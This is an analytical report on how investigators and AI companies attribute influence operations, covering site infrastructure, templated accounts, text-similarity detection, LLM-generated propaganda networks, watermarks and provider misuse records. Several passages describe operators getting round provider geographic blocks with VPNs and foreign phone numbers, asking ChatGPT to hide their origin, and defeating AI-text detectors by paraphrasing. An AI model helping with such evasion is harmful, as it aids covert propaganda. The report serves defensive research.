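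The second group, eighteen Armenian-language sites, provided a much better test. DFRLab drew them at random from a list of sites that the research company CheckFirst had attributed to Storm-1516. All eighteen stored images under short random names, such as nTCCV1Y.jpg, that used an unusually restricted set of letters and digits. DFRLab looked for the same pattern on 43 other Armenian outlets, both mainstream and pro-Russian, and found it on none.

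With no match among 43 sites, the true rate could still be as high as about 7 percent, so this control cannot rule out an obscure publishing tool that some unrelated outlets also use. Other findings are harder to explain by a shared tool. The sites shared 476 identical image files, usually under a different name on each site, even though they used sixteen different themes. On 13 May, fifteen sites received the same image within 45 minutes to illustrate the same article, which accused Armenia's prime minister of "economic terrorism". Each site stored the image under a new style of random name, and none used the old style afterwards. Independent publishers would not change their naming system on the same day, so the sites almost certainly had one operator or one supplier.

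Six of the eighteen had also moved to one IP address between November 2025 and January 2026, and their certificates date from the same twelve days in November. DFRLab doesn't report how many other sites use that address, so the coordinated timing is more informative than the address.

The third group was a check on the method. It consisted of established Turkish outlets that had published stories about Armenia which Storm-1516's accounts then promoted. Here the traces produced several apparent links, and none of them held up:

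- Three outlets had used one IP address, but never all three at the same time.
- Other shared addresses belonged to Cloudflare.
- Several outlets used the same advertising and analytics platforms, as many Turkish media sites do.
- A byline appeared both in the newspaper Aydınlık and on the Turkish site of China's state broadcaster. This was the only strong-tier match, and DFRLab judged it to be ordinary syndication.

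DFRLab states that its findings indicate a common origin within each of the first two groups but do not by themselves attribute the sites to Storm-1516 or to a named operator. That attribution came from outside the infrastructure analysis. A shared template or naming system does not identify the customer. The registrar, hosting company or advertising network may have records of who paid, but outsiders usually cannot see them.

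Shared infrastructure may not point to a single client. Graphika's *Glass Onion* describes 43 domains that posed as outlets such as the New York Times and the Guardian. Many of them shared IP addresses, registration dates and a page template. Two first appeared in a domain database within seconds of a site tied to Haixun, a Chinese company that Google had already linked to a pro-China campaign. Yet Graphika traced the content to 30 companies and three individuals in public relations and marketing, and some domains loaded material from several firms' servers at once. The sites were advertising space that many firms could sell to their own clients. Graphika could not tell whether the clients linked to the Communist Party knew that the outlets were fake. In such a network, investigators can use infrastructure to find the supplier, but they have to identify the sponsor of each article separately.

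### Invented journalists and templated accounts

Language models can invent journalists in bulk for fake news sites. Recorded Future collected the author profiles from CopyCop's 120 new sites in 2024 and counted 1,041 invented journalists. Most sites had ten, and four had twenty. The biographies repeated phrases such as "is an accomplished journalist" and "with years of experience". The journalists' email addresses followed one pattern, first name and surname at the site's domain, and Recorded Future confirmed more than 1,000 of them against the Gravatar hashes.

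Each address belonged to a single site, so no hash matched across sites, and the evidence was the regular pattern the sites shared. Stock phrases are the weakest part of that pattern, because models write similar biographies for anyone who asks, and so do many people. The repeated headcount is stronger evidence, because real newsrooms seldom have exactly ten writers each.

Operators sometimes put the same invented person on several sites. Two sites in DFRLab's Armenian-language group listed the same three journalists, and DFRLab could not find real journalists with those names. A shared byline can mean syndication or a common operator, so the first check is whether the writer exists.

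Templated names also appear on social media, for instance as a name followed by a string of digits. X suggests such usernames at sign-up, so many genuine users have them. Creation dates are more useful. If dozens of accounts that behave alike were created within the same few days, somebody may have opened them in bulk, although a major news event can also bring many people to a platform at once.

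### Times, places and connections

If a network posts mostly between nine and six on weekdays in one time zone and not at all at weekends, its operators may be office staff there. This evidence is weak, because software can post at any hour and a careful operator will post when the audience is awake.

In November 2025 X began to display a location on each profile, which it infers mainly from the network addresses the account has used. Within days, Euronews (2025) reported that dozens of pro-Russia and anti-EU accounts had been accused of misleading users, and Axios (2025) described accounts that posed as Trump-supporting American women but were labelled as based in Thailand. Fortune (2025) noted that nothing connected the newly exposed accounts to foreign states. Some labels were wrong. Fortune also found that the profile of the American author Hank Green listed Japan. According to Social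 Media Today, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, blamed some errors on an outdated method of estimating location. Travel and VPNs, which route traffic through another country, can also produce a wrong label.

Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026), in *Location transparency reduces activity by accounts misrepresenting their location on X*, compared 4,100 politically engaged accounts that claimed to be in the United States but showed another location with 4,100 whose location matched. The mismatched accounts posted more cryptocurrency, scam-related and misleading content, but were no more left- or right-leaning than the others. Nigeria was the most common location, and only one account showed Russia. That count is weak evidence about Russian activity, because users can choose to display a region instead of a country and competent Russian operators would probably hide their location. The comparison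 does show that a false claim to be American is at least as likely to come from a fraudster as from a state.

Some mismatched users have moved abroad. After X began displaying locations, posting by mismatched accounts fell relative to matched accounts by 29 percent in Africa and 24 percent in Asia, but barely changed in Europe. Chuai and colleagues take this as a sign that deliberate deception was more common in Africa and Asia, and they recommend treating a mismatch only as a contextual signal.

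An account's location may reveal little about who is behind a campaign if the account was paid to promote it. In fifteen of the campaigns against Armenia, DFRLab could identify a country for 224 posts, of which 118 came from the United States and four from Russia. DFRLab judges with moderate confidence that some of the accounts were paid for their posts. At least seven belonged to a commercial network that had promoted Storm-1516's stories before Hungary's 2026 election. An account that appears in two campaigns may therefore show only that the same contractor worked on both.

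Follower links have the same weakness. Operators often make new accounts follow one another so that they don't look empty, which leaves a tight cluster. But people with the same politics also follow each other, and some users follow back anyone who follows them. Pote, Flammini and Menczer (2026), in *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media*, found accounts from separate Egyptian, Cuban and Chinese campaigns using "follow-back" hashtags to gain an audience. They also connected a test X account to an online game, which made the account follow three cryptocurrency accounts without asking. A follow may therefore not be the user's choice.

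In that study, Pote and colleagues mainly examined the software from which accounts post, which Twitter then recorded with every tweet. Their data covered 43 influence operations that Twitter had taken down between 2018 and 2021. In one test they grouped accounts that used exactly the same mix of apps, and six of the ten largest groups mixed accounts from operations tied to different countries. One group combined Russian and Venezuelan accounts because both used Twibble.io, a commercial service that posts news feeds automatically. Another combined Russian and Iranian accounts because both used Twitter Lite, an official app. In a separate test, a Turkish cluster and a Russian one merged only because some accounts in each used Hootsuite, a popular tool for scheduling posts.

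One of their own links may be false as well. Across twelve campaigns, they found 48 apps with names that began with "erased" followed by digits, and concluded that the apps probably belonged to a service that different operators rented. They could not check this because the apps no longer exist. If Twitter gave deleted apps such names, the pattern would not be evidence of who ran them.

Pote and colleagues corrected for popular apps by shuffling the data 1,000 times, with each app's popularity held fixed, and keeping only the matches that rarely arose by chance. They then measured AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random campaign account above a random ordinary one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding app data to five other signals raised the median AUC from 0.56 to 0.64. X has since stopped publishing the app data, so outsiders can no longer use it.

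### Measuring similarity between texts

If accounts paste identical messages, a simple search finds them. For messages that differ slightly, investigators often use TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency. It gives each word in a post a weight that rises with the number of times the post contains it and falls with the number of other posts that contain it:

weight = count in the post × log(number of posts ÷ number of posts containing the word)

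Suppose a collection has four posts: "Mayor pocketed dam bribes", "Mayor pocketed dam cash", "Mayor denies bribes" and "Mayor visits school". With base-2 logarithms, "mayor" gets a weight of 0 because it occurs in every post. "Pocketed", "dam" and "bribes" each occur in two posts and get a weight of 1. The remaining words each occur in one post and get a weight of 2.

Cosine similarity then compares two posts. For each word they share, it multiplies the word's weight in one post by its weight in the other, then adds up the products. It divides this sum by the lengths of both lists of weights, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. The first two posts score (1 + 1) ÷ (√3 × √6), or 0.47. The first and third score 1 ÷ (√3 × √5), or 0.26. Identical posts score 1, and posts with no words in common score 0.

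In its Armenian study, DFRLab applied this method to posts on X about each story, counting pairs of consecutive words as well as single words. It treated scores above 0.75 as a sign of coordinated posting from a template. The same few accounts posted near-identical messages in eight to twelve campaigns, and they also promoted the same stories most often.

DFRLab acknowledges that people who report the same event use the same names and terms whether or not they coordinate. It also machine-translated about a tenth of the messages into English, which tends to make different wordings more alike. If the weights are calculated from posts about many stories, names peculiar to one story get high weights and all the posts about it look alike. Those names count for little if the weights come from that story alone. DFRLab doesn't specify which set of posts it used. A single match may be a coincidence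 or a copied post, but the same accounts matching on a dozen stories suggests a common source.

The failure rate of such methods is hard to measure on real campaigns because nobody has a complete list of the accounts involved. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) avoided this problem by planting invented campaigns among real messages from 195 Telegram channels that covered the wars in Gaza and Iran. They used a language model to write the planted messages and tested several detectors on them.

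Matching identical text found copy-and-paste campaigns perfectly, but its AUC fell to between 0.36 and 0.53, about the level of guessing, when each channel posted its own paraphrase. Looking for posts sent almost simultaneously worked when a campaign's channels posted within five minutes of each other, but failed when they spread their posts over six hours. TF-IDF did better, with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.93 for stories with distinctive invented names and 0.74 to 0.80 for vague claims without such names.

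The best method used sentence embeddings, lists of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, even in different languages. It found every campaign whose channels each posted four messages a day. When the channels each posted one vague message a day, an average of at most one of the ten channels that the method ranked as most suspicious belonged to the campaign.

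When set to catch 80 percent of the channels in the hardest quiet campaign, the embedding method also flagged 17 percent of the real channels. It flagged about 30 percent of those that collect open-source intelligence reports, 27 percent of those aligned with Iran and none of the Israeli ones. During the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran, however, TF-IDF flagged five of the eight Israeli channels. Channels that relay the same agencies or echo one another were the most likely to be wrongly flagged, so an investigator looking for quiet campaigns could accuse one political side far more often than another.

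### PromptPasta

In *PromptPasta* (2025), Alethea, a company that tracks online manipulation, describes the same problem in a real network of at least 400 X accounts that used language models to write many variations of one message. The accounts only replied to other people's posts. Many replies praised the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, in slightly different words but with the same adjectives, especially "honest" and "transparent".

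Alethea's detection software flags identical posts easily but had more trouble with these. The network averaged 390 posts a day, about one per account, roughly the rate at which the embedding method performed poorly in Antonakaki and Ioannidis's test.

Alethea linked the accounts mainly by how they were set up and how they behaved:

- Most had been created in batches on the same dates, and no major event explained the bursts.
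- Some shared a profile picture, and most pictures were stolen or came from stock photography sites.
- They made careless errors, such as the hashtag #Trump2021 and misspellings of Leavitt's first name.
- They posted mostly from 9 a.m. to 6 p.m. US Eastern time on weekdays.

The creation dates and reused pictures are the best evidence among these traces. Genuine supporters of Leavitt would also call her honest, and many people misspell her name. The posting hours are ambiguous because the accounts usually replied within 5 to 15 minutes of someone else's post, so their timing partly reflects when American media and influencers were posting.

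The accounts also contradicted one another. After the Justice Department announced in July 2025 that it would not release a "client list" from the Epstein investigation, some defended the decision and others attacked Trump and the attorney general, Pam Bondi. Alethea suggests that the models followed the mood of the posts they were answering instead of a fixed script. If so, a campaign's accounts need not agree with each other, and an investigator who expects a consistent message could miss part of the network. But two unrelated sets of accounts could also disagree in this way, and the main reason to treat these as one network is that both sets were created in batches on the same dates and had the same posting habits.

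One account posted what looked like a model's error message apologising for any confusion. Alethea tested several models and got the identical wording from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, though not every time. When Alethea asked Gemini about the message, Gemini's output was that it sounded like Google's, but this adds little because models are unreliable at recognising their own output. Alethea considers the match suggestive but not conclusive, and did not link the network to any particular actor or foreign government.

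## A network traced to a named employee

In August 2025, Graphika's *Falsos Amigos* described a network of websites and placed its operators in China, but could not identify them more specifically. Ten months later, the French agency VIGINUM traced the network to an individual at a Chinese state broadcaster.

The websites had names such as News Amigo, Khabar Asia and Actu Méridien, and posed as independent news outlets. Ten of the eleven published articles in English, French, Spanish or Vietnamese, all of them summaries or translations of English-language articles by CGTN, China's state-run international broadcaster. The eleventh, soleilactu.com, was an empty WordPress template. Sixteen accounts on Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Mastodon and X promoted five of the sites.

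The operators concealed who they were but barely hid where the articles came from. Every article ended with a "Reference(s)" box that linked to the CGTN original, and Graphika never found another source in these boxes. Graphika interprets the rewriting as a likely attempt to disguise the content's origin, but the boxes fit that reading poorly. The operators may simply have wanted versions for different audiences.

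### Linking the eleven domains

All eleven domains had the same registrar, Alibaba Cloud, and registrants in China, ten of them in Beijing. This is weak evidence of a link, since Alibaba sells domains to many Chinese customers. The dates are more useful. Seven domains first appeared between 5 and 7 December 2024, and three more on 13 and 14 March 2025. Two of them, amigonews.net and newsamigo.net, appeared 15 seconds apart, which suggests that one customer bought them together. The exception is videostory.com, which was first registered in 2000 and moved to Alibaba in September 2022.

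Graphika also compared security certificates and the codes that advertisers put in their pages. A Google tag sends visitor data to Google, and a Meta pixel sends Meta data on visits so that an advertiser can measure its campaigns. Unlike AdSense numbers, which are for sites that sell advertising space, these codes are mostly for people who pay to attract readers.

| Shared item | Domains |
|---|---|
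| Certificate | amigonews.net, khabarasia.com, myglobalnews.net, mynewspaper.net, namasteheadlines.com, newsamigo.net, newspaperamigo.com, soleilactu.com |
| Google tag ending in 29MF | mynewspaper.net, videostory.com, vietworldnow.com |
| Google tag ending in G89XZ | newsamigo.net, newspaperamigo.com |
| Google Ads code | actumeridien.com, vietworldnow.com |
| Meta pixel | newspaperamigo.com, vietworldnow.com |

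The certificate links eight domains and the codes link six. Three domains are in both groups, so the two kinds of trace together connect all eleven.

The certificate is a less certain link than the codes. Graphika identifies certificates by their hashes and doesn't list the domains each one covers, so the eight sites may have returned a hosting company's default certificate, as unrelated customers' sites would. Without the certificate, the codes would still link six domains. Khabarasia.com would be a seventh, because a news site on videostory.com included the same X account. The link to the other four would then depend on registration dates, similar designs and shared content.

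The timing of the shared content makes it good evidence. CGTN dated one article 4:30 a.m. on 26 June 2025, Beijing time. All ten active sites published versions of it, with the same date and minute in their source code. If they posted at that moment, their operators must have had CGTN's text in advance, since summarising and translating take time. But publishing software usually lets users set an article's date, and a script that copies an article can also copy its date. In that case, the match links the ten sites to each other, because they used the same unusual method, but it doesn't show inside access to CGTN. Independent records of when the pages first appeared could show which explanation is right, but Graphika reports none.

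The social media accounts were easier to connect to the sites because they linked to them or shared their articles, and used the same names and logos across platforms. A link is weak evidence, because anyone can create an account and put any address in its profile. Shared logos and near-identical posts are better evidence. All five Facebook pages were also created between February and April 2025.

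### Prompts in the image addresses

In the source code of four sites, the logo's address contained "DALL-E", the name of OpenAI's image generator. One included the description "vibrant and sleek logo design for a news website". These words probably came from the logos' file names. At the time, ChatGPT named a downloaded DALL-E picture after the tool and the opening words of the prompt, and WordPress keeps an uploaded file's name in its web address. An operator who downloaded a logo and uploaded it without renaming the file would therefore have published part of the prompt.

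The prompts also mention intended readers. Those on namasteheadlines.com and khabarasia.com refer to South Asian and Asian audiences, and those on mynewspaper.net and newsamigo.net include "youthful global design" and "children aged 8-16". ChatGPT may have added the adjectives, because it expands a short request into a longer prompt before DALL-E generates an image. The age range more likely came from the operator because it is so specific.

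These addresses are strong evidence of which model made the logos, but no trace identifies the model that wrote the articles. Graphika judged that AI very likely produced most of the articles, citing emojis, flowery phrases such as "lighting up the path" and closing lines that addressed a particular readership, such as "For young news enthusiasts and global explorers alike". A person could write any of these. Similar closing lines on site after site are better evidence of AI writing, because they look like instructions about the audience that a model repeated in its answer.

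### Why Graphika stopped at "very likely located in China"

Graphika uses "very likely" to mean a probability of 80 to 95 percent. It based that judgment on the registrar, the registrants' locations, the locations of Facebook page managers, and a company name on a certificate.

Facebook shows the countries from which people manage a page. Four of the network's five pages had a manager in China, and the fifth showed no location. A false Chinese label is less likely than a false American one, because China blocks Facebook and people there usually reach it through a VPN. The labels are good evidence that some of the operators worked in China, but a marketing contractor in Beijing would get the same label as a state broadcaster.

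Of the four findings, only the certificate identifies an organisation. One domain's certificate listed Global International Video Communications, a state-owned company that CGTN and China's main state broadcaster, CCTV, set up in 2010. Most certificates list no organisation. A public certificate authority is supposed to check a company's identity before listing it, which makes the name much harder to fake than a registration entry.

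Graphika doesn't specify the domain. It is presumably one of the three outside the shared certificate, since otherwise eight domains would list the company. The most likely is videostory.com, which is much older than the others and has a name that suits a video agency. If so, a state-owned company held the domain on which one of the ten news sites ran, and whoever controls a domain decides what its subdomains show. That would be strong evidence of who operated that site, but it would bear on the other ten only through a Google tag on two of them and an X account shared with a third. Graphika used the certificate only as evidence of location.

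The network's Facebook pages bought advertisements, and the name of one beneficiary, the party on whose behalf an ad runs, matched the name on a CGTN Digital employee's LinkedIn profile. Graphika could not confirm that they were the same person.

Such a match is stronger evidence when the name is rare. Suppose that 300 CGTN Digital employees have LinkedIn profiles and that one person in 5,000 has the advertiser's name. The chance that at least one of the 300 matches by accident is about 6 percent. If an advertiser who did work there would always match, the likelihood ratio is about 17. For a name that one person in 500 has, the chance of an accidental match rises to 45 percent and the ratio falls to about 2. Chinese names written in Latin letters are often closer to the second case, because many different names have the same spelling. Graphika doesn't give the name, which protects somebody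 who may be uninvolved but also prevents readers from judging how strong the match is.

Graphika wrote that it could not attribute the network to a specific actor from open sources. CGTN was the obvious suspect because the sites published only its articles, but those articles are public, and an admirer, a contractor or a content farm could have fed them to a language model.

### What VIGINUM added

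VIGINUM published its findings on 4 June 2026 and counted 13 sites in the network. It called the operation Fawn Mianju, a mixture of English and Chinese that roughly means "mask of the perfect person". In its monthly digest, Human Rights in China described the report as uncovering direct links between the sites and CGTN (HRIC, 2026). Stella Robertson's June 2026 article for Domino Theory gives a fuller account, but it relies on coverage by the French newspaper Le Monde and is therefore two steps removed from the evidence.

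Most importantly, the administrator of Actu Méridien, the French-language site, had left a login trace that identified him as a senior project manager at CGTN Digital. Robertson doesn't explain what the trace was. It may have been a user name, which WordPress publishes by default for anyone who has written a post. Many people use the same user name across the web, so it can lead to a professional profile with a real name and an employer.

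A login trace is better evidence than the name on the advertisement because it comes from an account that could run the site, whereas an advertiser may only have paid for publicity. If the trace was a user name, it was probably also rarer than a personal name. Someone could have created an account in the employee's name to frame CGTN, but they would have needed to control the site already. They would also have had to build a network that praised China for more than a year, with almost no audience, in the hope that an investigator would notice the trace.

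The other findings are weaker on their own:

- **Code repository.** The manager's page on GitHub, where programmers share code, contained projects for connecting websites to language models so that the sites could partly automate their content. That fits the operation, but many web developers have written similar code. If VIGINUM used the GitHub page to identify the administrator, the projects are also not independent evidence.
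- **Unlisted page.** Actu Méridien had a page, hidden from search engines, that was modelled on CGTN's website. Anyone can copy a public design, but few people without a connection to CGTN would have a reason to do so on a page that no reader was meant to find.
- **Several servers.** An analyst at VIGINUM told Le Monde that running the site on multiple servers suggested "an actor with resources". This is weak evidence, because cloud companies sell such a setup as a standard service. Robertson writes that Alibaba's cloud hosted the sites, but Graphika lists Alibaba only as registrar, and its data place ten of the eleven on Amazon's network.
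- **Uniform writing.** The articles varied little in sentence length and punctuation. This supports the judgment that AI wrote them, but edited news summaries can also be uniform.

The likes on the network's posts are weak evidence of who ran it. Actu Méridien's early Facebook posts received as many as 2,000 likes, but from late April 2025 each received one. Graphika interpreted this as a sign of artificial amplification. According to Domino Theory, nearly 40 percent of the likes on the most popular posts came from users in Burundi who mainly engaged with Chinese content. Those likes could have come from accounts rented from a supplier or from real people who saw the advertisements.

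An employee's login does not by itself prove that the employer ordered the work, since the manager could have run Actu Méridien privately. The hidden page and the state-owned company's certificate make that unlikely, as does the name on the advertisement, if the match is genuine. No published evidence establishes whether the advertiser and the administrator are the same person. If they are two people, a private project is even less likely.

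VIGINUM's conclusion about the whole network also depends on links between the sites. Actu Méridien is not among the eight domains that share a certificate, and the only code it shares with another site is the Google Ads code on vietworldnow.com. VIGINUM may have found more links, but in Graphika's data, that code, the publication times and the near-identical design connect the administrator to the other sites.

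| Level | Answer in this case | Traces |
|---|---|---|
| Content | AI very likely wrote most of the articles | Stock phrases, emojis, remarks to the audience, uniform sentences |
| Model | DALL-E for four logos, unknown for the articles | Prompts in image addresses |
| Account | Unknown | None |
| Operator | A CGTN Digital project manager for one site, and probably CGTN staff for the rest | Login trace, code repository, unlisted page, advertiser's name; for location only, registrants and page managers |
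| Sponsor | CGTN, and through it the Chinese state | Company certificate, CGTN's state ownership |

The table omits registration dates, shared certificates, advertising codes and publication times because they link the sites to one another. In the EEAS's terms, VIGINUM's findings would move the network from state-aligned to state-linked because they show the concealed connection.

### What a watermark would have shown

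If every logo and article had contained a watermark identifying the company whose model made it, a detector would have confirmed the source of the four logos with "DALL-E" in their addresses. It could also have identified the source of the network's other logos and cover pictures, which Graphika judged to be AI-generated without identifying a tool for most of them. The detector would also have worked on files from a more careful operator, because renaming a file before uploading it removes the prompt from its name but leaves the watermark in place.

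A watermark in the articles could have raised the judgment that they were AI-generated from "very likely" to nearly certain, and given the first evidence of which company's model wrote them. It would not have helped identify the operator and would have done little to link the sites, because text from all of the company's customers would carry the same watermark.

A watermark also would not have identified the account, unless it included a customer's identifier and the company agreed to look it up. The leaked prompts were a better lead to the account. If OpenAI still had the relevant logs, it could have searched them for the wording in the image addresses and found the account that requested the logos.

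## What AI companies see in their own records

The logo addresses of Falsos Amigos contained fragments of prompts that OpenAI had received in full. A company that runs a model on its own servers can store every prompt it receives and every reply the model generates. It also collects sign-up data, such as an email address, a phone number and payment details, and connection data, such as IP addresses and times of activity.

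Operators can falsify much of the sign-up and connection data. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations that used the company's model, Claude. In one of them, users who worked for Iranian state propaganda institutions got around Anthropic's block on Iran with VPNs and foreign phone numbers, but repeatedly named their locations, institutions and jobs in their conversations with Claude. Prompts are often the most revealing part of the record, because a user who wants a useful answer has to explain the task.

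### From one account to a campaign

Many investigations start with a tip. Anthropic found a Russian-run operation at a radio station in the Central African Republic after a tip from INPACT/All Eyes on Wagner, which investigates the Wagner mercenary group. It found a Kenyan operation after OpenAI warned it about repeat offenders on OpenAI's platform. Others start when automated systems flag prompts typical of campaign planning.

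The company then looks for other accounts run by the same operator. In one case in Bangladesh, Anthropic traced 29 accounts to one person who generated fake news in support of the Awami League, a party ousted from power in 2024. The operator's program, fake_news_3.py, always requested 15 headlines, three invented stories and 15 image prompts. A pattern this regular could reveal the operator's new accounts even if their sign-up details were different.

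The last step is to search the open web for the generated text. In a case from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), a user linked to Rybar, a Russian network of Telegram and X channels, asked for seven tweets in one prompt. OpenAI found six of them on six X accounts, none of which had a declared connection to Rybar. OpenAI could see that the tweets came from a single request, but anyone comparing them from outside would have seen differently worded messages from apparently unrelated accounts, which text-similarity methods handle badly.

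The match shows where the text came from, but not who runs the six accounts. OpenAI could not determine how the text reached the accounts. They also seem to have posted material that its models had not generated, so their operators may have been customers of a content supplier.

### The International Burke Institute

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community in Israel. The institute publishes a "sovereignty index" of nearly 200 countries. Russia ranks fourth in the index, according to Šlerka's *International Burke Institute* (2026).

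OpenAI concluded that the accounts very likely originated in Russia. Their users wrote prompts in Russian and connected through VPNs, since OpenAI does not allow access from Russia. They mostly asked for English comments, which they posted on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram, and they told ChatGPT to hide any sign that the writer was Russian. One user made logos for a dozen Telegram channels aimed at Germany, the United States, France, Poland and Türkiye, and repeatedly asked for summaries in Russian of what those channels were doing.

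The Russian prompts alone prove little, because many Israelis speak Russian and a genuine Israeli institute could employ Russian speakers. But such employees would not need a VPN to reach ChatGPT and would have little reason to hide their first language. The Russian summaries also suggest that someone was monitoring channels in languages they did not read easily. OpenAI has not published the connection data that might justify the "very likely" judgment.

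OpenAI's models had not produced the articles on the institute's website. OpenAI checked 36 articles linked to the institute's listed experts and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere on the internet. Kate Hooper and two co-authors at the Migration Policy Institute wrote one of the copied articles, but the site credited it to Kate Howell, an Australian professor of food chemistry, and used her photograph. OpenAI interprets the false credits as an attempt to hide the articles' sources. In this case, the similar names also suggest that someone, or a script, looked up the wrong name by mistake.

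If ChatGPT's output had been watermarked, a detector could have flagged the social media posts. It would have correctly found nothing on the website, because people had written the copied articles and none of the rest came from OpenAI's models. Anyone who tested only the website's articles would have found no reason for suspicion, even though the website was the core of the operation.

A translation slip in an article about Germany was more useful. The article mentioned "the Svetofor coalition", meaning the alliance of Social Democrats, Greens and liberals that Germans call the *Ampelkoalition*, or traffic-light coalition, after the parties' colours. *Svetofor* is Russian for "traffic light". OpenAI notes that several Slavic languages use the word, and infers that software translated the article from a Slavic original. The spelling favours Russian, because the Ukrainian word is *svitlofor*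 and the Bulgarian one *svetofar*. The slip is strong evidence of the draft's language, but it doesn't show which country the writer was in.

Slips like this are becoming rarer. Brandt points out in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that AI let the operators promote the institute in several languages without the mistakes that used to expose such campaigns. The operators had asked ChatGPT to remove such clues from their posts, but this slip remained in an article that had not gone through ChatGPT.

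No public evidence establishes who sponsored the Burke Institute. *Leaked Kremlin Files Reveal Russian Plot to Spread Chaos Across Europe* (Blau, 2026) describes a proposal by the Social Design Agency, a Moscow company under US sanctions, to set up a research institute in Haifa with three Israeli founders. The first six months were to cost 8.8 million roubles, about $125,000. Blau found no indication that the Haifa institute ever opened. Another leaked plan, which Khodorkovsky's blog translated as *Projects 2026*, lists a think-tank website whose English version is already live. Both plans fit the Burke Institute, but the resemblance doesn't prove who built it. OpenAI found traces of real people in Israel who may have represented the Burke Institute, but could not determine how they were connected to the operators in Russia.

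Meta is similarly cautious in its *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026). It names the Social Design Agency as the company behind other networks it removed, but links the Burke network only to "actors in Russia".

The institute denies any link to foreign information operations. In a statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI links Tel Aviv-based think tank to Russian influence operation*, it says its library has "full source attribution", which the Howell article contradicts. Brandt reports that at least three current or former experts at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, appeared on the institute's list without having heard of it. Radim Polčák, a vice-rector of Masaryk University in Brno, told Šlerka the same. The denials from people on the list are good evidence that the institute lies about its staff, but they have no bearing on whether Russians run it.

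### A campaign made with other companies' models

Provider records can also expose a campaign whose content came from elsewhere. In February 2026 OpenAI reported on a ChatGPT user it associated with Chinese law enforcement. In mid-October 2025 the user asked for help planning a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister that month. ChatGPT refused. At the end of October the user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on the same campaign.

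According to the status report, the campaign had launched a Japanese hashtag meaning "right-wing symbiont". OpenAI searched for it and found small numbers of posts on X, Pixiv and Blogspot from late October, alongside memes that accused Takaichi of far-right ties. In November, accounts with the same memes switched to a more idiomatic version of the phrase. If the user had invented the campaign, newly created accounts would be very unlikely to post the same odd phrase at the same time.

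None of the posts appeared to come from OpenAI's models, so neither a watermark in ChatGPT's output nor a search for copies of that output would have detected the campaign. OpenAI learned of it because someone asked ChatGPT for help with paperwork.

Another of the user's documents described a website that published personal information about more than 20 dissidents, and called it a "pro-Japan exhibition hall". The same words form the logo of revealscum.com, which OpenAI had linked to the Spamouflage network in 2024.

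The user's claims about scale are harder to assess. One document mentioned 300 operators in a single province, and another described tests of the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. OpenAI could not confirm the tests and said it could not prove or disprove all the user's claims. People reporting to their superiors have reasons to exaggerate, so one unflattering figure is easier to believe. Of more than 50,000 posts by the user's unit on Western platforms, fewer than 150 received over 300 shares or comments.

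OpenAI doesn't explain what connects the user to law enforcement, although the documents describe interrogations and other police work. It calls the user "an individual associated with Chinese law enforcement", which falls in the second-vaguest category of Smith and colleagues' scheme. Wording in that category leaves open whether the government ordered the work.

### What the companies concluded, and how firmly

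OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) adds two Chinese cases. In "Data Center Bandwagon", users posed as Americans and blamed data centres for rising electricity prices. In "Tech and Tariffs", users attacked American trade and technology policy. The table compares the companies' conclusions about these and selected other cases.

| Case | Source | Conclusion about the operator or sponsor | Confidence and limits |
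|---|---|---|---|
| Burke Institute | OpenAI | Operators in Russia | "Very likely"; role of people in Israel unknown |
| Data Center Bandwagon | OpenAI | Staff of a private Chinese technology company that works for provincial governments | "Likely" |
| Tech and Tariffs | OpenAI | Activity aligned with the Chinese Communist Party's interests | "Likely"; institution not established |
| About 70 fake news sites | Anthropic | LKM Company, a French advertising agency | No grade; clients not confirmed |
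| Russian state media | Anthropic | Users who supplied outlets such as RT and Sputnik | "High confidence" |
| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | Anthropic | Officials of the United Arab Emirates | "High confidence" |
| Pro-Awami League fake news | Anthropic | One person in Bangladesh | No grade; no proof that the party was involved |
| Kenyan political tweets | Anthropic | A local operator, plausibly aligned with the ruling coalition | Identity unknown |

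The companies are usually more certain about who used an account than about who paid for the work. LKM's sites switched political sides, apparently depending on the client. Because 318 articles covered the Democratic Republic of Congo and usually supported its government, Anthropic suspects that one or more clients had a stake in the country's conflict with Rwanda, but it could not confirm who they were.

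The published evidence for the two "high confidence" judgments differs greatly. For the Russian outlets, Anthropic found text generated by Claude reproduced word for word in a public post by Sputnik Africa. In the Emirati case, the main published evidence is a file of standing instructions that named senior officials as the intended recipients of the work. But a contractor hoping for business might also address its reports to officials who had not asked for them. The operator of a Malaysian campaign, for instance, sought a contract with the country's communications regulator. Anthropic may have better evidence for the Emirati link, but it hasn't published it.

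### Matching a text against stored outputs

In the Rybar case, OpenAI started with its own outputs and searched the web for copies. A company can also start with a suspicious article submitted by an investigator and look for the most similar text among everything its model has generated. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, the company concludes that its model probably wrote the article.

Krishna and colleagues proposed detecting AI-generated text by searching stored model outputs in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (2023). Their paraphrasing model cut the detection rate of an existing detector, DetectGPT, from 70.3 to 4.6 percent. They then searched a database of 15 million generated texts for the closest match to each paraphrase. This was usually the original, because paraphrasing preserves most of the meaning. The search caught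 80 to 97 percent of the paraphrases while wrongly flagging 1 percent of human-written texts.

Searching a company's records for matching outputs requires no hidden signal in the text, and it can identify the account that requested the text. A watermark can do that only if it differs for each user. The evidence is much stronger for a whole website than for one article. Suppose an investigator submits 200 articles from one site. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, about two would match by chance, probably with outputs requested by unrelated customers. If 150 matched outputs from a single account, chance would not be a plausible explanation.

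Short comments are harder to trace. A large provider generates far more than 15 million replies a day, so a one-line post praising a minister will resemble many unrelated stored outputs. Running a text through a paraphraser several times can also defeat detectors that search stored outputs, as Sadasivan and colleagues found in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023).

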